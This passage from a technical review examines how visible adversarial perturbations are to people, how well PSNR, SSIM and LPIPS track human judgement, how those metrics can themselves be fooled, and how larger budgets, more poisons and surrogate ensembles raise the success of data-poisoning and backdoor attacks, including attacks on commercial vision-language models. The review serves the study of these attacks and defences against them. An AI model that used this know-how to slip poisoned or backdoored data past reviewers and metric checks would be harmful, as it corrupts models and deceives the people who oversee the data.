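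In *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, Fort (2025) reports that when perturbations were kept within the usual budget of 8/255, successful attacks "not infrequently" changed what people saw as well. A self-ensemble of this kind combines predictions from many layers of one network, which receives noisy copies of the image at several resolutions. Fort was responding to an attack whose code had a bug that let perturbations grow to as much as 160/255. In two of Fort's examples, the model classified a house as a road and the sea as a mountain, and a lecture audience given a short list of classes mostly agreed with the model.

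Two chosen examples can't show how often this happens. The note gives no vote counts and doesn't say what the audience called the unaltered pictures, which matters because the images were only 32 by 32 pixels. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2024), a corrected version from the team behind the original attack, reports that some perturbations within 8/255 contained recognisable features of the wrong class, but others did not. Fort's observation is plausible for some thumbnails, but it is weak evidence about full-sized photographs.

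### What could happen to labels

An annotator normally sees one picture and can choose the correct label. Most of these experiments removed the correct label from the choices or cut most of the viewing time, because the effect is otherwise hard to measure. People made relatively few errors when Veerabadran and colleagues asked them to name single perturbed images, even at a perturbation size of 16/255.

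In the cat-and-truck experiment, people chose the predicted picture about 56% of the time, which corresponds to a d-prime of 0.21. If a perturbation shifted an annotator's evidence between two labels by that much, the share of annotators labelling a picture correctly would fall from 99% to 98.3% for a clear picture and from 80% to about 73.5% for an ambiguous one. This rough estimate assumes that judging resemblance and labelling objects are equally noisy tasks, which nobody has tested. If it is even roughly right, the effect matters mainly for pictures that annotators already disagree about.

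For a clean-label attacker, any drift in what annotators see is probably a nuisance, because feature collision works only if the annotator labels the altered frog "frog". An annotator swayed towards "airplane" would give the airplane-like features the right label. Drift would instead help an attacker who wants honest annotators to supply wrong labels.

Judgements without a clear right answer may be more vulnerable to perturbations. Someone choosing the better of two similar generated images faces much the same task as Veerabadran and colleagues' participants, and a shift of a few percentage points across thousands of comparisons could affect a model trained on them. Elsayed and colleagues suggest that someone could alter a politician's photograph to make the politician look less trustworthy. But the experiments tested only resemblance to physical objects, and Veerabadran and colleagues leave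 open whether perturbations can influence impressions such as trust.

Altered examples can also affect how people judge later, unaltered ones. *L-WISE* (2024) used a robust model to choose training pictures of suitable difficulty and to perturb them so that their true category was easier to recognise. People who learned from these pictures were more accurate on unmodified test images. The reported gain comes from selection and enhancement together. Because the perturbations were meant to help learners, the result doesn't show whether poisoned examples in an annotator's training material could do lasting harm.

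The small thumbnail test by Bartoldson and colleagues still comes closest to measuring labelling error. If their three raters had correctly named all the altered pictures that the classifier got right, they would have mislabelled about 9.5% of the altered test set. The attack didn't cause all of those errors, since the raters also got some of the originals wrong. The figure is also probably too high for attacks on ordinary models. No study appears to have measured how many wrong labels perturbations cause in a working annotation project.

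## Tests of SSIM, PSNR and LPIPS against human ratings

Experiments with people take time and money. *SCOOTER* estimates that testing a single attack costs about £215. Many papers instead report a *full-reference metric*, a formula that scores an altered image by comparing it with the original. The most common are PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS. Several groups have compared such metrics with human judgements of perturbed images, and their results range from near-perfect agreement to no agreement.

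### How the three metrics work

PSNR is the average squared error on a decibel scale, so it always ranks images of the same size as the L2 norm does and shares all of its weaknesses. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* (Zhang, Isola and colleagues, 2018) gives the well-known example of blurring, which changes a picture a lot to the eye but little in L2.

Wang, Bovik and colleagues published the structural similarity index (SSIM) in 2004. They first tested it against people's ratings of pictures compressed with JPEG and JPEG 2000. SSIM compares two images through a small window that slides across both. At each position, the program computes the mean brightness $\mu$ and the variance $\sigma^2$ inside the window for each image, and the covariance $\sigma_{xx'}$, which measures how closely the two patterns rise and fall together:

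$$\text{SSIM} = \frac{(2\mu_x\mu_{x'}+C_1)(2\sigma_{xx'}+C_2)}{(\mu_x^2+\mu_{x'}^2+C_1)(\sigma_x^2+\sigma_{x'}^2+C_2)}$$

The constants stop the formula from dividing by nearly zero. On the 0-to-255 scale, the usual values are $C_1 \approx 6.5$ and $C_2 \approx 58.5$. The score for the whole picture is the average over all window positions, and identical pictures score 1.

If a perturbation leaves the mean unchanged and is unrelated to the texture beneath it, the formula shrinks to:

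$$\text{SSIM} = \frac{2\sigma^2+C_2}{2\sigma^2+\sigma_n^2+C_2}$$

Here $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the original texture and $\sigma_n^2$ is the variance of the perturbation. The pixel-fine checkerboard of eight steps has a variance of 64. Its SSIM score is 0.48 in a perfectly flat sky and 0.98 in grass whose values typically vary by 40 steps. SSIM therefore reproduces the masking effect of texture, which no pixel norm does.

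But SSIM ignores how fine a pattern is. With the standard window, the smooth blotch of eight steps scores at least 0.98 everywhere in the same sky, because it barely changes across a small window. SSIM therefore scores the blotch higher than the checkerboard, although people should find the blotch easier to see.

Zhang and colleagues built LPIPS, short for Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity, from a neural network trained to classify photographs. The program feeds both images through the network and records the features at several layers. At each position in a layer, it scales the list of features to length 1, multiplies each feature by a learned weight, and takes the squared difference between the two images. It then averages over positions and adds up the layers:

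$$\text{LPIPS}(x,x') = \sum_l \frac{1}{H_l W_l}\sum_{h,w}\big\| w_l \odot (\hat y^{\,l}_{hw} - \hat y'^{\,l}_{hw}) \big\|_2^2$$

Here $H_l$ and $W_l$ are the height and width of layer $l$, $\hat y$ and $\hat y'$ are the scaled features of the two images, and $\odot$ multiplies the lists item by item. A higher LPIPS score means a bigger difference between the images, the opposite of SSIM.

The LPIPS weights come from BAPPS, a collection of about 484,000 human judgements gathered by Zhang and colleagues. In most of them, a person saw a 64-by-64-pixel image patch and two distorted versions of it, then chose the version closer to the original. The distortions included noise, blur, colour shifts, warping, compression and the flaws typical of images produced by image-processing networks, but not adversarial perturbations.

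*Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (Ghildyal and Liu, 2023) reports that LPIPS with AlexNet scores 69.8% on the test portion of BAPPS, compared with 63.2% for L2 and 63.1% for SSIM. Even a perfect metric would score below 100%, because people often disagree about which version is closer to the original. On the 12,227 examples where all five people agreed, LPIPS matches their choice 92.4% of the time, compared with about 80% for L2 and SSIM. LPIPS is therefore clearly better at this task, while SSIM does about as well as L2, a pixel norm.

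### One image, several scores

Two papers can correctly report different SSIM values for the same pair of images because versions of SSIM differ. *DSSIM* (2022) notes that Wang and colleagues recommended an 11-by-11-pixel window that gives most weight to its centre. The popular library scikit-image uses an evenly weighted 7-by-7 window by default, and *Image Thresholding* (2026) kept the default settings. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Structural Similarity* (2021) compares ten public versions of SSIM, which differ in the window they use, whether they shrink the image first, and how they treat its borders. Some use only brightness, not colour.

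These choices can matter a great deal for fine perturbations. The table applies the formula to the eight-step checkerboard in a flat area.

| Perturbation | One way to compute SSIM | Another way |
|---|---|---|
| Grey checkerboard | 0.48 at full size | 1.00 after averaging two-by-two blocks |
| Checkerboard in blue only | 0.83 averaged over three colours | 0.99 after conversion to grey |
| Grey checkerboard five pixels from a sharp edge of 100 steps | 0.48 with a plain 7-by-7 window | 0.96 with a plain 11-by-11 window |

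In the first row, shrinking the picture removes the checkerboard completely. In the second, blue contributes only about 11% to the grey value. In the third, the larger window includes the edge, which counts as texture and raises the score. The recommended weighted window would give about 0.55 because it puts little weight on pixels that far from its centre. Real photographs mix many kinds of area, so differences between whole-picture scores will usually be smaller.

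LPIPS scores depend on the network used to compute them, so a score means very little unless the network and version are reported. Zhang and colleagues offer versions with AlexNet, VGG and SqueezeNet, and *A Systematic Performance Analysis of Deep Perceptual Loss Networks* (2023) tests many other networks and choices of layer. Laidlaw and colleagues found that distances computed with AlexNet were about twice as large as those computed with ResNet-50. They also left out the learned weights and took the square root of the sum, so an unweighted score of 0.25 becomes 0.5 on their scale.

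### Agreement when people see the original

*Perceptual Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification* (Fezza, Bakhti and colleagues, 2019) introduced the first rated collection of adversarial images. The team altered 12 photographs with six attacks, each at five strengths, to make 360 images. Eighteen people in a laboratory saw each image beside its original and rated the damage from 1 ("very annoying") to 5 ("imperceptible"). The team then compared the average ratings with three norms and fifteen metrics, which did not include LPIPS.

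| Measure | Linear correlation | Rank correlation | Typical error in rating points |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAD | 0.977 | 0.973 | 0.28 |
| PSNR | 0.962 | 0.958 | 0.36 |
| SSIM | 0.936 | 0.939 | 0.42 |
| L2 | 0.914 | 0.958 | 0.53 |
| L0 | 0.885 | 0.915 | 0.61 |
| L-infinity | 0.517 | 0.645 | 1.12 |

The other twelve metrics had linear correlations between 0.835 and 0.942. Most Apparent Distortion (MAD) ranked highest. It treats faint and obvious distortions differently, using a model of contrast sensitivity and masking for the faint ones.

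Fezza and colleagues conclude that norms are unsuitable and that full-reference metrics are a solid alternative. The table supports this for L-infinity but not for L2, which has the same rank correlation as PSNR and a higher one than the other metrics except MAD. L2 and PSNR tie because all the images were the same size, so the two measures put them in the same order. PSNR's higher linear correlation comes only from how well the fitted curve turned each measure into ratings.

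Fezza's result seems to contradict that of Sen and colleagues, who found that L2 matched human judgments poorly. But Sen and colleagues deliberately compared very different patterns, such as dots, boxes and changes to the whole picture. Fezza's six attacks all follow the gradient of one classifier, so their perturbations may have differed mainly in strength, which L2 measures well.

High correlations are also easier to get when the strengths vary this much. The five FGSM settings ran from 0.002 to 0.4. For comparison, 8/255 would be about 0.03 if pixel values go from 0 to 1. Any measure that separates ruined pictures from nearly untouched ones will correlate with the ratings, even if it can't separate barely visible changes from invisible ones. SSIM's typical error of 0.42 is nearly half the step from "imperceptible" to "perceptible, but not annoying", which is the step that matters to an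 attacker.

Sen and colleagues computed SSIM with the plain 7-by-7 window for pictures with just-noticeable changes, and the scores were not similar. For the panda picture, the scores for the FGSM perturbation and for the change to the whole picture differed by far more than chance would explain.

Sen and colleagues found that distances between features in the last hidden layer of the classifier Inception V3 also failed to track visibility. For the macaw image, the median distance at the just-noticeable point was 1.8 for scattered red dots and 13.6 for the PGD perturbation. The PGD perturbation targeted the same network, so it moved those features a long way with little change to the pixels, and the feature distance overstates how visible that change is. LPIPS also relies on classifier features, but this result doesn't refute it directly because LPIPS uses several layers and calibrates them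 on human judgements.

### LPIPS and the same-or-different test

Laidlaw and colleagues tested LPIPS on adversarial images with a procedure borrowed from Zhang and colleagues. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk saw one picture for a second, a blank screen for a quarter of a second, and another picture for a second, then answered "same" or "different". The study collected about 14,000 answers for 2,800 pairs of an original and an altered photograph. It also included pairs of identical pictures, and workers called only 4.1% of these different.

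The altered pictures came from seven attacks at three strengths each. Laidlaw and colleagues invented two of the attacks, PPGD and LPA, which limit the LPIPS distance instead of a pixel norm.

| Attack | Limits | Share called "different" |
|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | 2/255, 4/255, 8/255 | 7%, 11%, 39% |
| L2 | 2.4, 4.7, 9.4 | 8%, 12%, 51% |
| JPEG-based | 0.0625, 0.125, 0.25 | 6%, 16%, 51% |
| Slight warping | 0.025, 0.05, 0.1 | 8%, 17%, 37% |
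| Recolouring | 0.03, 0.06, 0.12 | 14%, 42%, 75% |
| PPGD | LPIPS 0.25, 0.5, 1 | 7%, 9%, 25% |
| LPA | LPIPS 0.25, 0.5, 1 | 14%, 27%, 45% |

For the pixel budgets in the first row, taking 4.1% as the false-alarm rate gives a d-prime of about 0.3 at 2/255, 0.5 at 4/255 and 1.5 at 8/255. These figures are rough because they pool many people and the simple d-prime formula doesn't quite fit a same-or-different test. They still suggest that 8/255 is much easier to notice than 4/255, at least for someone who has just seen the original. Laidlaw and colleagues made these perturbations against classifiers trained to resist them, so an attack on an ordinary model might look different.

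For each attack and strength, the study compared the average LPIPS distance with the share of "different" answers. The correlation was 0.94 for LPIPS with AlexNet and lower for L2 and SSIM. Even with an untrained network, LPIPS correlated more strongly with the answers than L2 did.

This is the best result for any of the three metrics on adversarial images, but it concerns averages over many pictures, which hide how much pictures differ within the same attack. If people notice a perturbation in every sky and miss it in every lawn, a metric can predict the average correctly without predicting whether they will notice it in a given picture. The LPIPS limit also controlled visibility only loosely in the two attacks that used one. At a limit of 0.5, people noticed 9% of the PPGD pictures and 27% of the LPA pictures. Some of this gap may exist because PPGD's perturbations stayed further below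 the limit.

### Single images without the original

People rated how real or modified single images looked, and *SCOOTER* correlated the average rating of each altered image with its scores on fifteen full-reference metrics, including PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS. Three of the six attacks used to alter the images recolour them, and the other three redraw them with an image generator.

The correlations below are rank correlations, signed so that a positive value always means agreement with human ratings. The last column gives the average number of ratings per rated image.

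| Attack | Best metric | Worst metric | Ratings per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| SemAdv (colour) | TOPIQ, 0.459 | SSIM, 0.071 | 9 |
| cAdv (colour) | PieAPP, 0.169 | VIF, −0.087 | 3 |
| NCF (colour) | PSNR, 0.149 | WaDIQaM, 0.029 | 2 |
| DiffAttack (generator) | TOPIQ, 0.267 | CW-SSIM, 0.005 | 2 |
| AdvPP (generator) | TOPIQ, 0.097 | CW-SSIM, −0.156 | 10 |
| ACA (generator) | TOPIQ, 0.135 | CW-SSIM, 0.039 | 2 |

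TOPIQ, a recent metric that uses neural-network features, correlated best with human ratings for four of the six attacks, but its correlation for cAdv was slightly negative. No metric tracked human ratings across all six. LPIPS was never the best, and its correlation on single images stayed below 0.46 for every attack, compared with 0.94 on averages.

Noisy ratings may partly explain these low correlations. An average of two people's ratings is noisy, which limits how strongly any metric can correlate with it. SemAdv had nine ratings per image and the highest correlation. But AdvPP had ten, and its best correlation was below 0.1, so a shortage of ratings can't be the whole explanation.

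The question people answered probably matters more. A full-reference metric measures an image's distance from its original, which *SCOOTER*'s participants usually didn't see. A photograph can differ greatly from its original and still look natural, for instance if a blue car turns red, while a small recolouring of a face can look wrong. Dataset reviewers don't have the original either, so *SCOOTER*'s near-zero correlations are more informative for them than Fezza and colleagues' high ones. However, *SCOOTER*'s attacks were very different from norm-bounded noise, for which the correlations could be higher.

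*SCOOTER* also tested scores that compare whole collections of images. One of these, the Fréchet distance, summarises the features of all the real pictures and of all the altered ones, then measures how far apart the two summaries are. NCF got by far the best Fréchet score, although people found its pictures the most obviously altered.

Papers on newer metrics mostly test them on familiar distortions. *A new Image Similarity Metric* (2026) uses BAPPS, which contains noise, blur, warping and neural-network artifacts. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) uses the same dataset to test low-level similarity.

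Another option is to ask a vision-language model whether a picture looks modified, which doesn't require the original. *SCOOTER* tried this with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. GPT-4o rated 96% of the real photographs as real. It rated 89% to 95% of the altered pictures from four attacks as modified, but only 61% of those from ACA and 29% of those from AdvPP. People also found AdvPP the hardest attack to spot. Later models may do better.

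### Perturbations aimed at the metric

LPIPS is built on a neural network, so it is vulnerable to adversarial perturbations, as other networks are. Ghildyal and Liu demonstrated this with the BAPPS examples on which all five people agreed. They took the distorted image that the metric ranked closer to the original and perturbed it until the metric ranked it farther away than the other. The table covers only examples where the metric agreed with people before the attack. The PGD attack had a budget of just under 4/255, and the other attack changed a single pixel of a 64-by-64 patch.

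| Metric | Rankings reversed by PGD | Rankings reversed by one pixel |
|---|---|---|
| L2 | 24% | 43% |
| SSIM | 54% | 18% |
| LPIPS with AlexNet | 78% | 82% |
| LPIPS with VGG | 88% | 66% |
| DISTS | 21% | 67% |

A reversed L2 ranking is not very concerning, because a perturbation can't change an L2 distance by more than its own L2 length, so a small one can only reverse pairs that were nearly tied. LPIPS's original rankings agreed with people most often, but the perturbations that reversed them averaged only about 1.3 steps per value.

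Ghildyal and Liu checked by eye that the changes were imperceptible but did not test other viewers. The PGD changes were plausibly imperceptible, since people saw a difference in only 11% of Laidlaw's pairs at 4/255. This is more doubtful for the single-pixel changes, since Sen and colleagues' participants noticed even one altered colour value about half the time.

An attacker can fool a metric without having access to it. Ghildyal and Liu made 2,726 slightly warped pictures that reversed the ranking of LPIPS with AlexNet. After they added a small PGD perturbation, the pictures also reversed up to 43% of the correct rankings by LPIPS with VGG, 26% of those by SSIM and 12% of those by L2.

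These attacks produce large metric differences where people see almost none. Passing off a poisoned image as stealthy requires the opposite error, a visible change with a good score, such as the blotch in the sky for SSIM. This error can occur without an attack on the metric itself, because an attack program that searches for the strongest perturbation under a limit on some metric will favour changes that the metric underrates, whether or not people can see them. This may be part of why people noticed so many of the LPA pictures.

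In *R-LPIPS*, Ghazanfari, Garg and colleagues (2023) tried to make LPIPS more resistant to attack by retraining it on BAPPS while perturbing one of the two distorted versions at every step. On distortions from image-processing networks, attacks with a budget of 8/255 cut the score of ordinary LPIPS from 83.5% to 70.0%, and that of R-LPIPS from 83.0% to 75.2%. Without any attack, however, R-LPIPS scored 70.9% on noise, blur and other traditional distortions, against 74.6% for the original. Most poisoned images contain noise, so this loss could matter.

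Ghazanfari and colleagues' second demonstration is less convincing. They searched for perturbations within an L-infinity limit of 0.05 that made the LPIPS distance as large as possible, and nearly every image ended up above 0.5. R-LPIPS gave the same images very small distances, which they consider correct because they judge the perturbations nearly imperceptible. But 0.05 is about 13/255 if pixel values run from 0 to 1, and Laidlaw's participants noticed 39% of the perturbations at 8/255, so some of the high LPIPS distances may have been right. Without human ratings of these particular images, we can't tell whether R-LPIPS is more robust than LPIPS or just less sensitive.

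*LipSim* (2023) offers a metric with a mathematical guarantee of robustness. Its evaluation uses only human judgements of which of two versions is closer to an original, because the same-or-different answers for its main dataset were not public.

### Whether any score marks the limit of detection

Choosing which of two distorted pictures is closer to the original is a different task from deciding whether a picture has changed at all. In a BAPPS example, both versions may be obviously damaged, or both may look unchanged. A metric can rank them correctly in either case without showing how large a distortion must be before people notice it.

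The same-or-different part of BAPPS comes closer to testing detection, but researchers usually score it as a ranking too. They sort the pairs by distance and check whether the pairs that people called the same come first, as *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* explains. Multiplying every distance by ten would leave the score unchanged, so a good score doesn't establish a detection threshold. The results are also modest. According to *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Linear Prediction as a Perceptual Metric* (2023), LPIPS had an average precision of 46.9% in one of the two categories of distortion, compared with 55.9% for a method that needed no training data.

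Papers nevertheless treat certain values as the point where changes become visible. Ghazanfari and colleagues cite Laidlaw and colleagues for the claim that people can see a difference once LPIPS exceeds 0.5. The cited study doesn't establish this, because most people answered "same" for both attacks at a limit of 0.5. At a limit of 1, they still did so for 75% of the PPGD pictures and 55% of the LPA pictures.

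A cut-off such as SSIM above 0.95 is no better founded, and two examples show that it can't work in general. In an image of 224 by 224 pixels, the white square of seven by seven pixels in a black area touches fewer than 1% of the window positions. The image therefore scores above 0.99 even if SSIM is zero at every one of those positions, although anyone would see the square. When the eight-step checkerboard is spread over a picture that is half flat sky and half grass, the score is about 0.73, although people would find the checkerboard hard or impossible to see at normal size.

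To validate a detection threshold, researchers would have to show people altered and unaltered pictures and report hit rates and false-alarm rates at each score, with the software settings, image size and viewing distance fixed. No published study appears to have done this for PSNR, SSIM or LPIPS on adversarial images. Laidlaw and colleagues released their pictures with the participants' answers, so anyone could begin without recruiting new volunteers. A threshold from their data would apply only to people who have just seen the original.

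## What a larger budget buys an attacker

Attackers accept more visible poisons because faint changes often have too little effect on the model. Several groups have measured how much a larger perturbation increases an attack's success.

### Why larger changes work better

In feature collision, the attacker has to move a frog's features to where an airplane's features are. For small changes, the distance any one feature can move is roughly limited by the budget times that feature's total sensitivity to the pixel values:

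$$|F_j(x_p)-F_j(x_b)| \lesssim \varepsilon \sum_i \left|\frac{\partial F_j}{\partial x_i}\right|$$

Here $F_j$ is a single feature, $x_b$ is the base image, and $x_p$ is the poison. Doubling ε roughly doubles the distance each feature can move. The attacker rarely moves all features the full distance at once, because a pixel change that helps with one may hurt another.

We can also show, without any approximation, that the best poison under a limit of 8/255 is at least as good as the best one under 4/255, because every image within 4/255 of the original is also within 8/255. *Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2020) describes the extreme case: without any limit, the best poison is the target image itself. That would be a plain picture of an airplane labelled "frog", which any reviewer would catch.

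Matching a poisoned image's features to the target's is not enough if training then changes those features. When Shafahi and colleagues retrained a whole network with one poisoned frog, the early layers adjusted until the frog's features were back among those of other frogs, and the network still classified the target airplane correctly. The early layers can't adjust when the victim retrains only the last layer. In their dog-and-fish test, that layer also had 2,048 weights for about 1,800 images, so it could fit any single unusual image. For both reasons, a limit of 2/255 was enough there.

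### A limit or a penalty

Shafahi and colleagues' original attack, which used a penalty instead of a fixed limit, minimised a sum of two terms:

$$\|F(x_p)-F(x_t)\|_2^2 + \beta\,\|x_p-x_b\|_2^2$$

The first term is the gap between the poison's features and those of the target $x_t$. The second is a charge for changing pixels, with β as the price. At the minimum, the slope of the sum is zero, which gives:

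$$x_p - x_b = -\frac{1}{2\beta}\,\nabla \|F(x_p)-F(x_t)\|_2^2$$

So the change to each pixel is proportional to how much changing it further would narrow the gap. A penalty therefore sets the tradeoff between visibility and strength separately for each image. If a small change closes most of the gap, the picture stays nearly clean because there is little left to gain. If the gap is wide and further changes keep narrowing it, the perturbation can grow until it ruins the picture. Under a fixed limit of 8/255, an image that needed a change of only 3/255 may still get the full 8/255.

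Neither a penalty on the size of the perturbation nor a hard limit guarantees a clean picture. *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues, 2020) shows a cat that the penalty version of feature collision made unrecognisable. It also shows an extremely noisy airplane from the convex polytope attack, which uses several poisons whose features surround the target's. That attack had a hard limit, but a loose one of 25.5/255. The original papers had presented both attacks as clean-label.

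A penalty also makes attacks hard to compare, since the same penalty weight β can produce a faint change in one image and an obvious one in another. Schwarzschild and colleagues therefore limited every attack in their benchmark to a perturbation of 8/255.

### The trade in image classifiers

Shafahi and colleagues overcame the problem of retraining by mixing a faint copy of the target into each base image before perturbing it. At opacity γ, the mixture is γ times the target plus (1 − γ) times the base. At 30% opacity, the overlay changes the base by 30 steps wherever the two images differ by 100, which is nearly four times 8/255. The overlay is guaranteed to stay within 8/255 only if the opacity is about 3% or less.

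With 50 poisoned images and an overlay opacity of 30%, about 60% of the attacks made the network classify a bird as a dog. Fewer attacks succeeded at a lower opacity. The researchers judged by eye that 30% overlays were often hard to recognise in thumbnails and that 50% overlays were noticeable. They concede that the frog images with an airplane mixed in did not always look clean. This fits the vision research, since a faint airplane is a coarse pattern.

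Schwarzschild and colleagues measured how a tighter limit affected four attacks. They first reproduced each attack in roughly its original setting, then repeated it at 8/255, with 100 trials each time. The two backdoor attacks in the table use a small patch as their trigger.

| Attack | Original limit | Success | Success at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | None (penalty) | 92% | 7% |
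| Convex polytope | 25.5/255 | 88% | 80% |
| Clean-label backdoor | 16/255 | 86% | 10% |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor | 16/255 | 69% | 59% |

Feature collision and the clean-label backdoor depended heavily on the larger changes. The 7% result doesn't contradict the perfect score at 2/255, because here the victim retrained the whole network. The convex polytope attack lost only eight points when its perturbation limit fell by more than two thirds, and that difference could be chance. Most of the noise in the airplane image was probably unnecessary.

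The ten-point drop for the hidden-trigger backdoor could also be due to chance. A note beside the results gives the attack's original limit as 8/255, but the rest of the paper gives it as 16/255. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019), which introduced the method, also found little difference between budgets of 8, 16 and 32 when the victim fine-tuned an existing model.

The clearest sweep for poisoning comes from *Sleeper Agent* (2021), which plants a hidden trigger in networks trained from scratch. With 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images poisoned, the results were:

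| Budget | Success rate |
|---|---|
| 8/255 | 37% |
| 10/255 | 56% |
| 12/255 | 63% |
| 14/255 | 78% |
| 16/255 | 85% |

Each figure is uncertain by six to nine points, but the success rate clearly rose with the size of the perturbation, by about six points per step.

*Witches' Brew* also attacks networks trained from scratch, using gradient matching. Each training image shifts the network's weights in some direction, and Geiping and colleagues perturb the poisons so that their combined shift points the same way as the shift a mislabelled target would cause. With 1% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, the attack succeeded 90% of the time at 16/255. On Schwarzschild and colleagues' benchmark, it succeeded 45% of the time at 8/255 against the same type of network. The two tests used different targets, so the smaller budget may not explain the whole drop.

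On ImageNet, a collection of over a million full-sized photographs, the attack succeeded on eight of ten targets (80%) at 8/255, with one network trained per target and only 0.05% of the images poisoned. The larger images probably helped, because a 224 by 224 pixel image has 49 times as many values as a CIFAR-10 thumbnail, and the attacker may change each value by up to eight steps.

The 0.05% is also more concentrated than it sounds, because all the poisons for a given target came from one class. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so 0.05% of the collection is half of an average class. Someone reviewing only that class would find that about half the pictures were perturbed, and would have many chances to learn what the perturbation looks like.

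Geiping and colleagues needed a larger budget when they didn't know the victim's model. Against Google's Cloud AutoML, a service that trains a model on uploaded images, they used a budget of 32/255. The service's model ranked the wrong label they were targeting first in one of five runs and in the top five in every run.

These results are five to eight years old, but researchers still use the methods as test cases. *SAGE* tests its defence against feature collision, gradient matching and bullseye polytope, which also surrounds the target's features with poisons.

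### A current sweep on commercial models

The best sweep of budgets on current models comes from Zhao and colleagues' M-Attack-V2, which pushes a model's description of a picture towards a different, chosen image. It attacks models that are already trained, so the results show the general trade-off between budget and strength, but the rates don't carry over to poisoned training data. The last column gives the older M-Attack for comparison.

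| Model | M-Attack-V2 at 4/255 | At 8/255 | At 16/255 | M-Attack at 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 13% | 44% | 68% | 40% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 20% | 51% | 64% | 40% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 19% | 49% | 58% | 24% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 20% | 69% | 94% | 88% |
| Grok 4.7 | 57% | 98% | 100% | 95% |

How visible an attack needs to be depends on the model it has to fool. Going from 4/255 to 8/255 added at least 30 points on every model, but doubling the budget again added 24 points on GPT-6 Astra and only two on Grok 4.7. An attacker targeting Grok would therefore gain almost nothing from 16/255, and the attack would be easier to notice, since people spotted 42% of the perturbed pictures at that budget and 27% at 8/255.

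Small differences in the table mean little. Another run at 16/255 gave 60% for GPT-6 Astra and 76% for GPT-6 Luna, and a larger test with 1,000 image pairs gave 53% and 61%. The definition of success is also fairly loose, because a language model judges whether the description is close enough to the chosen image. If the description has to contain every keyword that people assigned to that image, the rates for GPT-6 Astra fall to 4%, 13% and 21%, though they still rise with the budget.

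### Paying with more images

In a backdoor attack, the attacker can vary the share of the data that is poisoned as well as the perturbation budget. *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (2026) defines a "budget curve" as the smallest trigger strength that reaches a given success rate for a given share of poisoned data. The paper treats strength as a measure of how visible the trigger must be, but the experiments with people have shown that strength is only a rough guide to visibility.

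*Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (2019), a later paper on the clean-label backdoor, illustrates how perturbing images reduces the number an attacker needs. Adding the trigger to fewer than 300 correctly labelled but otherwise unperturbed images had no effect. When the images were also perturbed, 75 were enough for a success rate above 50% on half of the classes. Larger perturbations could have made the attack stronger, but the researchers capped the L2 norm at 300 on the 0-to-255 scale so that the labels stayed plausible. For a thumbnail, that cap allows a typical change of about five steps per pixel value.

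The exchange also works in the other direction. Schwarzschild and colleagues kept the limit at 8/255 and the training set at 2,500 images, and varied the number of poisons. In the first row of the table below, the attacker has a copy of the victim's model. In the other two, the attacker must use *surrogate models*, stand-ins that may resemble the real one.

| Feature collision at 8/255 | 25 poisons | 50 | 100 | 250 |
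|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known model | 22% | 23% | 59% | 93% |
| Unknown model, one surrogate | 7% | 7% | 5% | 17% |
| Unknown model, several surrogates | not tested | 20% | 33% | 69% |

When the attacker knew the model, using ten times as many poisons raised the success rate from 22% to 93% without a larger change to any single image. But the training set has only 250 images per class, so the last column amounts to poisoning an entire class. To estimate how many poisons an attacker could realistically place, Schwarzschild and colleagues searched Google Images for the ten CIFAR-10 classes and counted how many of the first 100 results came from each source. The largest source supplied between 5 and 14 of them, so even 25 poisons in a class of 250 is a generous assumption. More poisons did not help the two backdoor attacks, whose success rates never exceeded 10% in this setting.

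More poisons mean more chances to be caught, even if each one is as faint as before. If a reviewer has a 1% chance of flagging each poison, the chance of flagging at least one is 22% with 25 poisons and 92% with 250. Flagging one may not stop the attack, because a reviewer who deletes only that picture leaves the other 249 in place. *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification* (2025) notes the same risk for poisoned text, and finds that the gains shrink once about 5% of the data is poisoned.

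A larger budget may also make an attack easier to notice after training. In a test on a small classifier, *Dirty and Clean-Label attack detection using GAN discriminators* (2025) found that more poisons and larger perturbations each raised the success rate but lowered the model's overall accuracy. A developer might notice that drop without looking at any images. The effect depends on the attack, however, and *Witches' Brew* lowered accuracy by only about 0.1 percentage points.

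### Better surrogates and easier targets

Using several surrogates helped so much in the last row because a perturbation that fools several different models is more likely to fool one the attacker has never seen. *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* had already designed poisons to work on unknown models. In *Witches' Brew*, poisons made with one network succeeded 8% of the time against a network of a quite different design. Poisons made with six networks of three designs, including the victim's, succeeded 35% of the time, with the same number of poisons and the same 8/255 limit.

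Zhao and colleagues found a similar gain on commercial models. Adding two surrogates of different types raised M-Attack-V2's success on GPT-6 Astra from 60% to 73% at 16/255, while the average L2 change stayed the same. A better method can also make up for halving the budget. M-Attack-V2 at 8/255 did at least as well as M-Attack at 16/255 on four of the five models in the sweep, all but Gemini 3.8 Flash.

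Some targets are also easier than others. With the same opacity and number of poisons, Shafahi and colleagues succeeded on 53% of randomly chosen airplanes, but on 70% of the 50 airplanes the network had been least sure about. *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (2025) also finds that difficulty varies by target, most clearly when the attacker can poison only a little of the data. An attacker who is free to choose the target can therefore succeed with a smaller budget, but one who needs a particular photograph misread can't switch to an easier one.

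### Changes that survive cropping and compression

Developers often crop, shift and mirror training images at random to add variety, which can disrupt a perturbation that depends on exact pixel positions. With a budget of 16/255 and 1% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, the attack in *Witches' Brew* succeeded 100% of the time when the victim did not crop or mirror the images, and 33% of the time when the victim did. Success rose to 91% when Geiping and colleagues accounted for these changes while making the poisons.

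Compression matters for the same reason, because websites often recompress what people upload. Zhao and colleagues tested M-Attack-V2 on older models after moderate JPEG compression:

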